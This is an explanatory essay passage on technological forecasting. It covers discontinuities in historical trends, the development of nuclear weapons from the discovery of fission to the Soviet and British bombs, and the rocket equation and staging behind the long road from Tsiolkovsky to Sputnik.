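The last three intervals add up to 50 years, which is also his round figure for the time from the first serious work to important use. The 176 years are a poor guide to how long prerequisites go unused, because people can imagine a machine long before anyone could build it. A few very old ideas, such as flying, can also raise the average a great deal. The later intervals are more useful for planning. They suggest that even a working machine typically took decades to become important, though the averages include only inventions that eventually succeeded.

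### Jumps in technological trends

A capability can arrive late and still arrive suddenly. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* is one case study in a wider search for sudden progress, covering 37 technological trends. For each new record, the investigators extended the earlier trend, as either a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the record represented. They called anything above ten years a *discontinuity*. For an exponential trend,

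size in years = doubling time × log₂(new value / value expected from the trend)

Explosives show how the calculation works. The usual measure is how many kilograms of TNT would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years this figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons in 1945 reached about 4,500, a rise of about eleven more doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate. Using more detailed data, AI Impacts estimates that the jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

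Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once:

| Event | Measure | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | From 13 m to 62.5 m |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| Atlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 (two events) | Speed of a short message | From more than a week to less than a day |
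| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | From about 1 mile to 25 miles |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times the liner record |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Nearly double the earlier record |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | From about 2 to 4,500 times TNT |
| Intercontinental missile, late 1950s | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours |
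| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | From about 30 K to above 90 K |

Another five events clearly brought between ten and a hundred years of progress. A further 48 departed from their trends by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too irregular for the departures to mean much. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large, clear jumps. The investigators regard that as an upper limit for technology in general, because they chose many of the trends after suspecting a jump in them. The chance of a large jump in a given trend averaged about 0.1% per year.

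The size of a jump also depends on which trend the analyst extends. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the investigators used Royal Navy ships as a stand-in for earlier ships, and those had been growing at an accelerating rate. Extending that acceleration shrinks the jump to 11 to 13 years.

Several of the jumps happened more because somebody wanted to build something than because it had just become possible. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The Paris Gun carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. German engineers may have been able to build such a gun for some time but not thought it worthwhile. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other measures. When nobody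 cares about a record, it can stay far below what existing technology allows until one sponsor raises it by a large amount.

### Power per kilogram and power per dollar

The nuclear jump almost disappears when the measure is cost. AI Impacts estimated the price of explosive power equal to one ton of TNT, in roughly 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
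| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |
| US nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, early nuclear weapons were no cheaper than ordinary explosives and may have been far more expensive, but the evidence is thin. The estimate for the cost of making one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The nuclear figures cover whole bombs and the chemical ones only the explosive material, so the comparison probably understates the relative cost of TNT. There are also too few earlier prices to calculate a trend.

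Explosive power per unit of weight determines whether a single aircraft can destroy a city, and by that measure 1945 was a complete break. The large gain in explosive power per dollar, which determines how much destruction a given budget will buy, came later. AI Impacts attributes the jump in power per unit of weight to the gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. The bomb was a new way to reach an old goal, like the sequencing machines that replaced Sanger's method, but the difference between the old way and the new was far larger for the bomb.

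### Gradual progress behind a threshold

Two of the jumps came from technologies that had been improving steadily, one of which was aircraft. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour, an average speed that the fastest Atlantic liners did not reach until around 1909. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing takes more than 1,600 miles. Aircraft kept getting faster as their range grew, so when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours in 1919, the Atlantic speed record reflected sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed all at once.

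The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a new method overtakes the old one in speed, but needs another T years before it has enough range to compete. If the speed of the new method grows at a rate r_new and that of the old at r_old, then by the time the new method qualifies it is faster by a factor of

e^((r_new − r_old) × T)

Dividing the exponent by r_old converts the jump into years of progress at the old rate:

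(r_new / r_old − 1) × T

If the new method improves ten times as fast as the old one but takes ten years to gain enough range, the jump equals 90 years of progress at the old rate. If it has enough range from the start, T is zero and there is no jump, but the trend gets steeper when the new method takes the lead.

Speed and range were tied together more tightly for the intercontinental missile than for aircraft. A slow aircraft can cross an ocean if it carries enough fuel, but a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so a slow one falls short. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees needs an average horizontal speed of √(gd/2) to travel a distance d, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, that is about 8,000 miles an hour. Any missile that could cross the Atlantic would therefore be many times faster than a bomber,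 however gradually engineers had improved their rockets.

Someone who followed the range of aircraft or rockets could have roughly predicted both events, because the distance was known and the range was increasing. The record for crossing the Atlantic would have given them no warning of either. When a goal has a threshold, the components are a better guide than the headline measure, but only if forecasters know which threshold matters.

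### Why first versions are usually poor

A record can jump suddenly without a sudden change in what people can usefully do. Rick Korzekwa, who worked with the investigators, noticed that the first version of a new capability is almost always close to useless. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship would have been quicker for a text of more than about 1,400 words. Alcock and Brown barely made it across the Atlantic in a modified bomber.

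He explains this by the trade-offs designers make. The easiest way to pass a milestone is to improve whatever it requires and sacrifice the rest, so builders who want a bomber to cross an ocean give up its bombs to carry more fuel. A team that also insists on a practical product has a harder problem and probably won't be first. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, ahead of rivals whose designs had clearer practical value but were harder to get working. Builders also learn things from a crude first version that they would otherwise have had to work out in advance.

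The first nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception, since they were usable in war at once. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built them, needed a practical weapon quickly and in secret, and its materials were extremely scarce, so its engineers had to solve many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks that with plentiful material they would probably have first built a cruder device, too large or heavy to be a weapon.

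One critic replied that the first bomb could not have been weak, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, and engineers later had to work hard to make nuclear explosions smaller. Korzekwa answered that a crude device could have been too large to be practical even if its explosion was powerful. For example, one early plutonium design would have been too long to fit in an aircraft. He conceded that the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima was simple and still vastly more powerful than any conventional bomb. But he estimated that it contained about a billion dollars' worth of uranium, which was a strong reason not to build practice versions. Lasers also have an enormous physical advantage over other light sources, but the first one was of little use, which he attributed to the low cost of trying again.

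If he is right, the share of available resources that each attempt uses helps determine how much warning people get. When attempts use few resources, a weak version usually appears first, and others can see what is coming. But when each attempt uses a large share, its makers have reason to wait until they can build something that works well.

Korzekwa describes three other patterns, which he considers less certain or less surprising:

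- Progress often speeds up after a breakthrough. The first nuclear weapons filled the bomb bay of a large aircraft, and in less than ten years the United States had an artillery shell with a comparable yield. The broader investigation found something similar. Growth rates changed sharply in fifteen trends, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.
- Rapid progress often comes before a breakthrough as well. Explosive flash lamps from the Manhattan Project greatly increased the intensity of artificial light more than fifteen years before the laser.
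- Experts tend to disagree until the device works, as they did over penicillin, though they usually agree on what the open questions are.

He had not checked any of the patterns systematically, and many of his examples come from trends that the investigators had picked as possible jumps. Technology as a whole was also accelerating for most of the period from 1700 to 2000, and that alone could produce fast progress before and after almost any breakthrough. Computer hardware is a counterexample, because it improved at a remarkably steady rate through several changes in the underlying technology.

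### Can anyone always find a smooth measure?

The same critic objected more generally that an analyst with enough freedom to choose the measure, the starting date and the length of the period can make any invention look gradual. The claim that inventions arrive gradually would then fit any possible history, which would make it useless for prediction. For example, nuclear weapons look continuous in explosive power per dollar, and the steam engine looks gradual or sudden depending on which early device counts as the first.

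Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not proposing a law, and he counted nuclear weapons as an exception with identifiable causes. That answers the charge that his pattern fits everything, but the choice of measure is still a problem. It affects the discontinuity study just as much, since the *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of its time by one measure and about a dozen by another. The best protection is to choose the measure before looking at the data, based on the decision that depends on it. For example, a general in 1940 had reason to care about destruction per aircraft, and a finance minister about destruction per dollar.

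The critic would rather start from physics than from trends. A physicist could have estimated the energy released by splitting a uranium atom by comparing its mass with the masses of the lighter atoms it might split into. Nobody could have predicted that energy from centuries of data on gunpowder and TNT. Starting from physics is probably the better way to judge how large a jump could be, but it doesn't show when the jump will happen. The energy in a uranium nucleus was the same in 1920 as in 1945, but in 1920 nobody knew how to release it.

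## How did nuclear weapons become reachable within seven years of the discovery of fission?

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in December 1938, and the United States tested the first nuclear weapon about six and a half years later, in July 1945. After the discovery, several countries could have drawn up a workable plan for such a weapon, but during the war only the United States paid for the plants needed to make one.

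The development of nuclear weapons is a useful case for separating the effect of prerequisites from the effect of directed resources. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats it as a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War started nuclear programmes with much the same published physics. The experiment is messy because the countries helped, feared and spied on one another, and each was fighting a different war.

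### The knowledge that had to come first

Physicists knew by 1905 that radioactive materials release a great deal of energy, but they could not control its release. James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in 1932 gave them a new particle to bombard nuclei with. A year later the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases neutrons that cause more than one further reaction. He did not know which element, if any, would sustain a chain reaction.

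Enrico Fermi's team in Italy began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934. They were splitting nuclei, but they thought they were making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the correct explanation that year, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Physicists and chemists around the world missed it for four years, until Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann carefully repeated Fermi's work.

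According to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before the discovery of fission became public in January 1939. Within about a week of the news, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of it independently. By April, Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

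It was still unclear whether anyone could make a practical bomb. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which a uranium bomb needs, and separating it from the rest is extremely laborious. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, estimated in a memorandum that a bomb would need surprisingly little uranium-235. They wrote it in a few days, with no official mandate. Their estimate was much too low, which made the project look easier than it was, but the underlying physics was correct.

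The British government's MAUD Committee followed up the memorandum and concluded in 1941 that a bomb was much easier to build than American advisers believed. The advisers knew the same physics but thought a bomb was possible in theory and unlikely soon. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), the historian Alex Wellerstein credits the British conclusion, rather than Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, with pushing the United States towards a serious programme. He thinks the country would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 if the American assessment of early 1941 had stood.

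### Could the same money have bought a bomb in 1930?

A sponsor with $2 billion in 1930 almost certainly could not have produced a nuclear weapon within a few years. The sponsor could not have listed what to buy, because nobody knew that neutrons existed or suspected that a uranium nucleus could split.

Industry was much less of an obstacle. The Manhattan Project relied on companies that had developed their skills working for other customers. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and the engineering firm Stone & Webster built one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using almost 1% of all the electricity generated in the United States. The project also borrowed more than 12,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for its electrical equipment. Power stations, chemical engineering and precision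 manufacturing were all background technology that American industry already had in 1930, though on a smaller scale.

The missing knowledge was cheap by comparison. Small laboratory teams made the discoveries of 1932 to 1939, and even during the war, scientific work took only about 8% of the Manhattan Project's budget. The cheapest path to a bomb would therefore have cost only slightly more starting in 1930 than in 1939. But only someone who already knew which discoveries were needed could have taken that path. A real sponsor in 1930 could only have funded nuclear physics in general and hoped that something would come of it.

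Extra money might have helped somewhat, because more laboratories might have found the neutron sooner or noticed the mistake in Fermi's interpretation. But after 1934, good laboratories in several countries had the evidence for fission and misread it. Nobody took seriously the idea that a nucleus could split, and it's hard to estimate how far extra funding would have shortened the resulting delay.

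### What the United States spent

The United States had spent about $1.89 billion on the bomb by the end of 1945. The breakdown below is from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, with the shares rounded.

| Part of the project | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly separating uranium-235 | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, producing plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
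| Los Alamos, designing the weapons | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the fissile material, accounted for about 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending, compared with 4% for the laboratory that designed the weapons. About two thirds of all spending went to building plants rather than running them.

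In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of gross domestic product and 1% of federal outlays, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). That was a great deal for one weapon but a small part of national defence spending, which exceeded 40% of American output in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020). Ord calculates that the whole project cost as much as nine days of the war, and the country spent three times as much on tanks.

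At its peak in June 1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, or almost one American in a thousand. Turnover was high, so around half a million people worked on it at some point. DuPont hired more than 94,000 people at Hanford to maintain an average workforce of 22,500.

Scientists were scarcer than money or labourers. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that between 6,000 and 10,000 took part. Their salaries were a small part of the budget, which therefore understates how much the project depended on them. No country could have trained many more leading physicists between 1939 and 1945. The United States had strong universities and had gained many Jewish scientists whom Hitler had forced out of Europe.

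The planners underestimated the cost. The Congressional Research Service cites an early estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, guessed $400 million when he sought Roosevelt's approval for a larger effort, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The project ended up costing about five times as much as Bush had guessed.

One difficulty was that nobody knew how much material a bomb would need. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate was. He expected them to say within 25% or 50%, but they said it was probably right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere from ten to a thousand guests. The estimate was this uncertain even though the scientists were some of the best-informed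 people in the world and already had the main scientific prerequisites for a bomb.

Most of the spending also came late. From the creation of Roosevelt's Uranium Committee in October 1939 until September 1942, the government spent about $15 million. In the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much.

### Five routes to the material

A bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium, a new element that physicists could make from ordinary uranium in a nuclear reactor, then called a pile. James Conant, the chemist who oversaw the programme under Bush, counted five methods of producing one or the other, which he called "horses". The Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development* lists them as three ways of separating uranium (electromagnetic, gaseous diffusion and centrifuge) and two types of pile (graphite and heavy water). Arthur Compton, who led the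 plutonium work, treated the piles as one method and so counted four.

By May 1942 the programme's leaders had to decide which plants to build. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes five approaches, each expected to cost about $100 million. Conant could recommend all five or choose one, which might prove slow or fail. They looked equally promising to him, but he thought unforeseen delays could make one six months or a year slower than another. He wrote to Bush that dropping some of them at that stage might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the letter as an early statement of the case for parallel paths, which means pursuing several approaches to the same problem at once as insurance against failure.

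Fear of Germany made the expense seem reasonable. According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, Conant thought a three-month delay might be fatal. He reasoned that if several methods were likely to work, German scientists would probably get one to work too, so encouraging technical news made the project seem more urgent. He also worried that scientists whose methods he rejected might complain in public. Roosevelt approved the broad programme on 17 June and asked Bush whether he had the money.

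The favourite kept changing:

| Date | State of the race |
|---|---|
| December 1941 | Gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge look best |
| May 1942 | No front runner |
| Autumn 1942 | The electromagnetic method takes the lead, and the project drops the centrifuge |
| Late November 1942 | A review committee ranks gaseous diffusion first and doubts that the electromagnetic method can make enough material |
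| December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale gaseous diffusion and plutonium plants, and a medium-sized electromagnetic plant |

That autumn the programme's executive committee considered relying entirely on the electromagnetic method, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Within weeks, the reviewers wanted only a small electromagnetic plant. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* reports that Conant resisted because he thought only this method might produce enough uranium for a bomb in 1944. The medium-sized plant was a compromise. The material for the Hiroshima bomb came from electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion together, and none came from the centrifuge, which had been one of the two favourites in December 1941.

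Scherer counts four of the original five methods as carried into production, though they were not equally important. Heavy water had its own plants, but they took only 1% of the budget. A sixth method, thermal diffusion, was not on the May 1942 list and was added in 1944.

Groves saved further time by overlapping steps that engineers normally take in order. He began designing and building plants from very limited laboratory data, and the project skipped some of the usual pilot plants. This approach nearly failed. By the spring of 1944, no method of enriching uranium was performing well enough. That summer, scientists at Los Alamos confirmed that their planned design for a plutonium weapon would not work.

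The managers recovered because they had kept working on alternatives. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, took two weeks to reorganize the laboratory around a backup design that a small group had been studying. He had also suggested that the uranium methods could work in combination, each doing the part of the job it did best. The project succeeded partly by adding a method late and combining it with the others. Lenfle argues that later writers on parallel paths overlooked this and treated the methods as rivals from which a manager eventually picks a winner.

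With hindsight, the United States could have built the bomb for much less. Ord notes that the uranium side cost about three times as much as the plutonium side and produced fewer bombs. Hanford, Los Alamos, the other research and the test plant for plutonium together cost about $560 million, before overheads and raw materials. That is less than a third of the $1.89 billion the country spent, and probably a better estimate than the full sum of how hard the bomb was to build in 1942. The rest paid mainly for speed and for backup methods in case one failed. Few people would have called the backup wasteful in July 1944, when the plutonium design had just failed.

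### Germany and Japan

German officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939, before the war began, and the War Office set up a project immediately afterwards. Yet Germany's whole wartime nuclear programme had a budget of about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, which was just over half the cost of the electricity for one plant at Oak Ridge.

Germany could afford much more than it spent on its nuclear programme. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (2026), Manfred Popp, Piet de Klerk and Bruce Cameron Reed calculate that it spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, which was about as large a burden on its economy as the Manhattan Project was on the American one. This comparison leaves out the labour of some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers whom the Germans used to build the rockets. About a third of them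 died.

Popp and his co-authors conclude that a uranium bomb was beyond wartime Germany's industry. Germany produced about 85 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1943, less than a third of average annual American production in the war's last three years. They think Germany might have been able to build a few plutonium bombs if the government had begun an aggressive, well-organized project by about mid-1940, but they consider success very unlikely even then.

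In mid-1940 Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for a nuclear weapon. When the war turned against it, the military value of a bomb was easiest to see, but there was no longer time to build one. The government wanted quick results, and in December 1941 it ordered an end to research that would not produce them in time for the war. The army gave up control of the uranium project soon afterwards.

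Popp and colleagues mainly emphasize that no German physicist wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials never had a sound estimate of what a bomb would involve. They argue that Germany never started a bomb project, rather than starting one and failing. The historian Mark Walker, by contrast, thinks the scientists did as much as they could with the materials and resources they had. The two sides disagree mainly about the scientists, since both accept that the German state never attempted the industrial work.

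Even a good memorandum might not have been enough. When the British sent the MAUD report to Washington, Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The report had an effect only after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. Oliphant told Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley, about the British results, and both men then pressed the case in Washington. Germany lacked both the analysis and anyone with enough influence who wanted to act on it.

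Japan's programme had official interest and trained physicists, and it grew quickly to about 100 researchers in 1941. But uranium was hard to obtain, and the programme never came close to the industrial scale of the American one. Solving every theoretical problem would not have removed either obstacle.

### The Soviet Union and Britain

The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, but its priority fell sharply when Germany invaded in 1941. Work resumed in 1943 with only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Uranium was a serious constraint here too. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the programme, believed that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the start of the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

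Soviet spies supplied perhaps 10,000 typed pages of information. John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned of its contents. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who worked on the British programme and later at Los Alamos, passed on detailed documents about the weapons.

Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The two-year estimate comes from Richard Rhodes and rests mainly on Soviet scientists learning in March 1943 that plutonium offered a route to a bomb. Without espionage, they might not have learned this until the Americans' public report of August 1945. But they had few people and little uranium in 1943, so they could not take full advantage of the head start.

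Spying could not give the Soviet Union the plants or the workforce it needed to build a bomb. The Soviet project may have employed some 600,000 people in total, roughly as many as the American project had hired by the end of 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Britain was the first country to have good reason to believe that an atomic bomb could be built, and by 1941 its theoretical work was ahead of the Americans'. But it was fighting for survival, within range of German bombers, and never committed as much to the effort as the United States did. It joined the American project and sent scientists to Los Alamos. After the war the Americans stopped sharing nuclear secrets, and Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

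Britain tested its first nuclear weapon in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, although British scientists had worked openly on the American project. If technical knowledge had been the main thing a country lacked in 1945, Britain should have come second. It more likely came later because the Soviet government gave the bomb a higher priority and could direct more people and materials at it.

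### The value of knowing that it could be done

Before 1945, governments did not know whether a bomb would cost millions or billions, or take years or decades. Ord compares deciding whether to fund one to an auction in which every bidder pays but only a high enough bid wins, so a government that committed too little would lose its money and get no weapon.

Suppose officials think there is a one in five chance that $2 billion will be enough to build a bomb. On average they would spend $10 billion for each success, so the project is worthwhile only if the bomb is worth more than $10 billion to them. Once another country has built one for about $2 billion, the chance is close to one, and the bomb only has to be worth a little more than $2 billion. The real difference is smaller because governments can spend in stages and stop after bad news, but it could still decide whether a project goes ahead.

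The Soviet government behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. It expanded its programme in 1942, after learning that other countries were working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima. That public demonstration mainly made the government more willing to spend. The stolen documents also reduced the remaining work, because they showed which approaches worked. The two effects are difficult to measure separately because the government received both kinds of information within a few years.

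Secrecy could also reveal a bomb project. Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on one because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from journals.

German physicists, by contrast, kept publishing. About 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared in German journals during the war, many by physicists a serious bomb project would have needed. Peierls studied the German literature for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a large project. Military planners could not treat this as proof, since the papers might have been a deception. But the fear of a German bomb, which did most to justify the American budget, was mistaken, and some evidence against it had been published at the time.

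### Would someone have built it without the war?

The science would have arrived at about the same time without the particular people who discovered it. Lawrence wrote after the war that Philip Abelson, a physicist at Berkeley, had been close to discovering fission, and that the Americans would have found it within weeks if the Germans had kept it secret. Scientists also recognized the chain reaction quickly and independently, which suggests that no single person was essential to the idea.

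Official interest in fission began before the war, as the German meeting of April 1939 shows. The war also slowed some programmes by pushing German research towards quick results and making Soviet work a lower priority. Both countries might have had more time and money for nuclear research in peacetime.

The bomb could also have cost less. The $560 million spent mainly on the plutonium side would have come to roughly 0.02% of American output a year if spread over ten years, and several countries could have afforded that. A peacetime programme could also have developed reactors for electricity or ships first, so that much of the most difficult engineering was already done before work on a bomb began. The United States later spent a far larger share of its output on a rivalry without open war. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Apollo moon programme peaked at 0.4% of output,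 the same as the Manhattan Project.

There are also good reasons to doubt that anyone would have paid for a bomb without the war. When scientists first approached the American army and navy about fission, neither offered any money, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. The American programme was still small two years into the European war. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that American leaders would have rejected such an expensive project if they had not expected it to help against Germany. Lenfle thinks that without the urgency, the managers would have done more basic research first and would not have had a bomb for years. Without the persecution that preceded the war, Frisch and Peierls might have stayed at universities elsewhere in Europe and never written their memorandum for the British government.

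The later Soviet and British bombs are weak evidence that the weapon was inevitable, because both countries finished theirs after seeing the American one work and might not have built them otherwise. Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, argues that even the American programme could have ended differently. By December 1944 it was clear that Germany had no viable bomb project, but the United States accelerated its own work to use the weapon during the war. Makhijani believes this decision closed off a future without nuclear weapons. This history does show that the original reason for the project had disappeared before the project succeeded, but it is less convincing as evidence that nobody else would have built a bomb later. By then thousands of people knew how close the Americans were, and the Soviet government had been told.

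Without the war, a bomb in 1945 seems very unlikely, but one by the end of the 1950s seems more likely than not, provided that some of the great powers still regarded one another as enemies. Physicists would have understood by 1940 that a bomb might be possible, and reactors would have made it cheaper to pursue. The case for expecting a bomb by then is much weaker in a more peaceful world, since governments might have built reactors for power without paying to find out whether a bomb would work.

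## Why did orbital flight take more than fifty years from Tsiolkovsky's calculation to Sputnik?

Tsiolkovsky published the basic calculation for spaceflight in 1903, 54 years before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Orbital flight took that long because many of the necessary parts were not yet good enough, and nobody wanted to pay for better ones. A sponsor in 1903 could already have drawn up a fairly good list of those parts, whereas a sponsor who wanted a nuclear weapon in 1930 could not have known what to pay for, because nobody had discovered fission.

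Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, made the calculation. His *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) begins by ruling out two alternatives to the rocket. A small balloon carrying a kilogram of instruments to 27 km would need a skin five times lighter than cigarette paper, and even a gigantic balloon could not leave the atmosphere. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower could in theory fire a shell to 300 km, but everything inside the shell would briefly weigh about a thousand times as much as usual. A rocket avoids both problems because it can build speed gradually.

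### The rocket equation

A rocket speeds up by throwing mass backwards. If a rocket of mass m expels a small mass dm at a speed v_e relative to itself, conservation of momentum means that it gains a speed of v_e × dm/m. Adding up these gains from the starting mass m₀ to the final mass m₁ gives

Δv = v_e × ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the total gain in speed. Turned round, the equation gives the starting mass that a rocket needs for each kilogram left at the end:

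m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/v_e)

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s. The rocket launching it also loses speed during the climb, mostly to gravity and air resistance, so it needs a Δv of about 9.4 km/s.

| Propellant | Exhaust speed | Starting mass ÷ final mass |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 1 km/s at best | about 12,000 |
| Kerosene and liquid oxygen | about 3 km/s | about 23 |
| Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen | about 4.4 km/s | about 8.5 |

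Because the exhaust speed is in the exponent of the rocket equation, tripling it reduces the required ratio of fueled to empty mass to its cube root, from 12,000 to 23. A better propellant therefore helps far more than a bigger rocket.

Tsiolkovsky assumed that all the chemical energy of hydrogen and oxygen would become motion, which gave an exhaust speed of 5.7 km/s. He admitted that this was somewhat too high. At that exhaust speed, a rocket carrying three times its own mass in propellant would reach 7.9 km/s, which he described as almost enough to circle the Earth. He also showed why gravity makes a slow climb wasteful. If the engine's thrust only equals the rocket's weight, the rocket hangs in the air until the fuel runs out and then falls. If the thrust stays at twice the rocket's weight, a rocket climbing vertically still loses half the speed it would have gained without gravity.

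Tsiolkovsky overestimated exhaust speed, but his conclusion held because real engines can reach orbit with a larger share of propellant. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) presents his calculation, made 41 years before any rocket reached space, as a successful case of exploratory engineering, but acknowledges that it picked its examples to make that point.

### Why rockets have stages

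The final mass in the equation includes the tanks and engines as well as the satellite. With kerosene and oxygen, only about 4.4% of the starting mass is left when the rocket reaches orbit. If the tanks and engines make up 8% of the starting mass, a single-stage rocket can't reach orbit even without a satellite.

Engineers can instead put a smaller rocket on top of a larger one, with each supplying half the speed, or 4.7 km/s. When the lower stage runs out of fuel, 20.9% of the starting mass is left. The lower stage's tanks and engines, which make up 8% of the starting mass, then drop away, leaving 12.9% for the upper stage. If the upper stage has the same proportions, 12.9% of its mass, or about 1.7% of the starting mass, reaches orbit as payload. A 100-tonne rocket could then launch a satellite of about 1.7 tonnes.

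Tsiolkovsky developed the idea of staging in his essay on "cosmic rocket trains", which his *Selected Works* (2006) dates to 1929. Staging makes ordinary tanks and engines good enough to reach orbit, but gunpowder remains impractical. Putting the 84 kg Sputnik 1 into orbit with gunpowder would take about 1,000 tonnes of it, even if the casings weighed nothing.

Reaching orbit required a fast exhaust, a light structure, and enough control to point the rocket in the right direction, but it did not require a particular fuel. Tsiolkovsky preferred liquid hydrogen for his calculations. EBSCO's *Tsiolkovsky Proposes Using Liquid Oxygen for Space Travel* notes that hydrogen evaporates quickly and is hard to store. The rocket that launched Sputnik burned kerosene instead. Chemists later developed solid fuels much better than gunpowder, and in 1970 Japan launched its first satellite on a rocket that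 used only solid fuel.

### What existed and what rocket engineers had to create

Walter Dornberger, the officer who ran the German army's rocket programme, thought that the conditions for developing rockets first came together in the early 1920s. In *The German V-2* (1963), he names three prerequisites that were available by then: cheap light metals, oxidizers that people could handle, and reliable electronics. Other industries had developed all three for their own customers, but each still needed further development for use in rockets.

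| Need | Background technology by about 1930 | What rocket programmes still had to create |
|---|---|---|
| Oxidizer | Liquid oxygen, made for industry | Safe ways to load and burn it in a rocket |
| Structure | Light alloys, used in aircraft | Very light tanks, which later doubled as the rocket's outer wall |
| Fuel supply | Industrial and fire-fighting pumps | Compact turbine-driven pumps that could empty large tanks in about a minute |
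| Engine | Small experimental combustion chambers | Large chambers with cooling to stop them melting |
| Guidance | Gyroscopes for ships and aircraft | Instruments that could measure speed in flight and cut off the engine at the right moment |
| Electronics | Radio | Equipment to report from the rocket during flight |
| Aerodynamics | Wind tunnels for slower aircraft | Shapes that stayed stable at several times the speed of sound |

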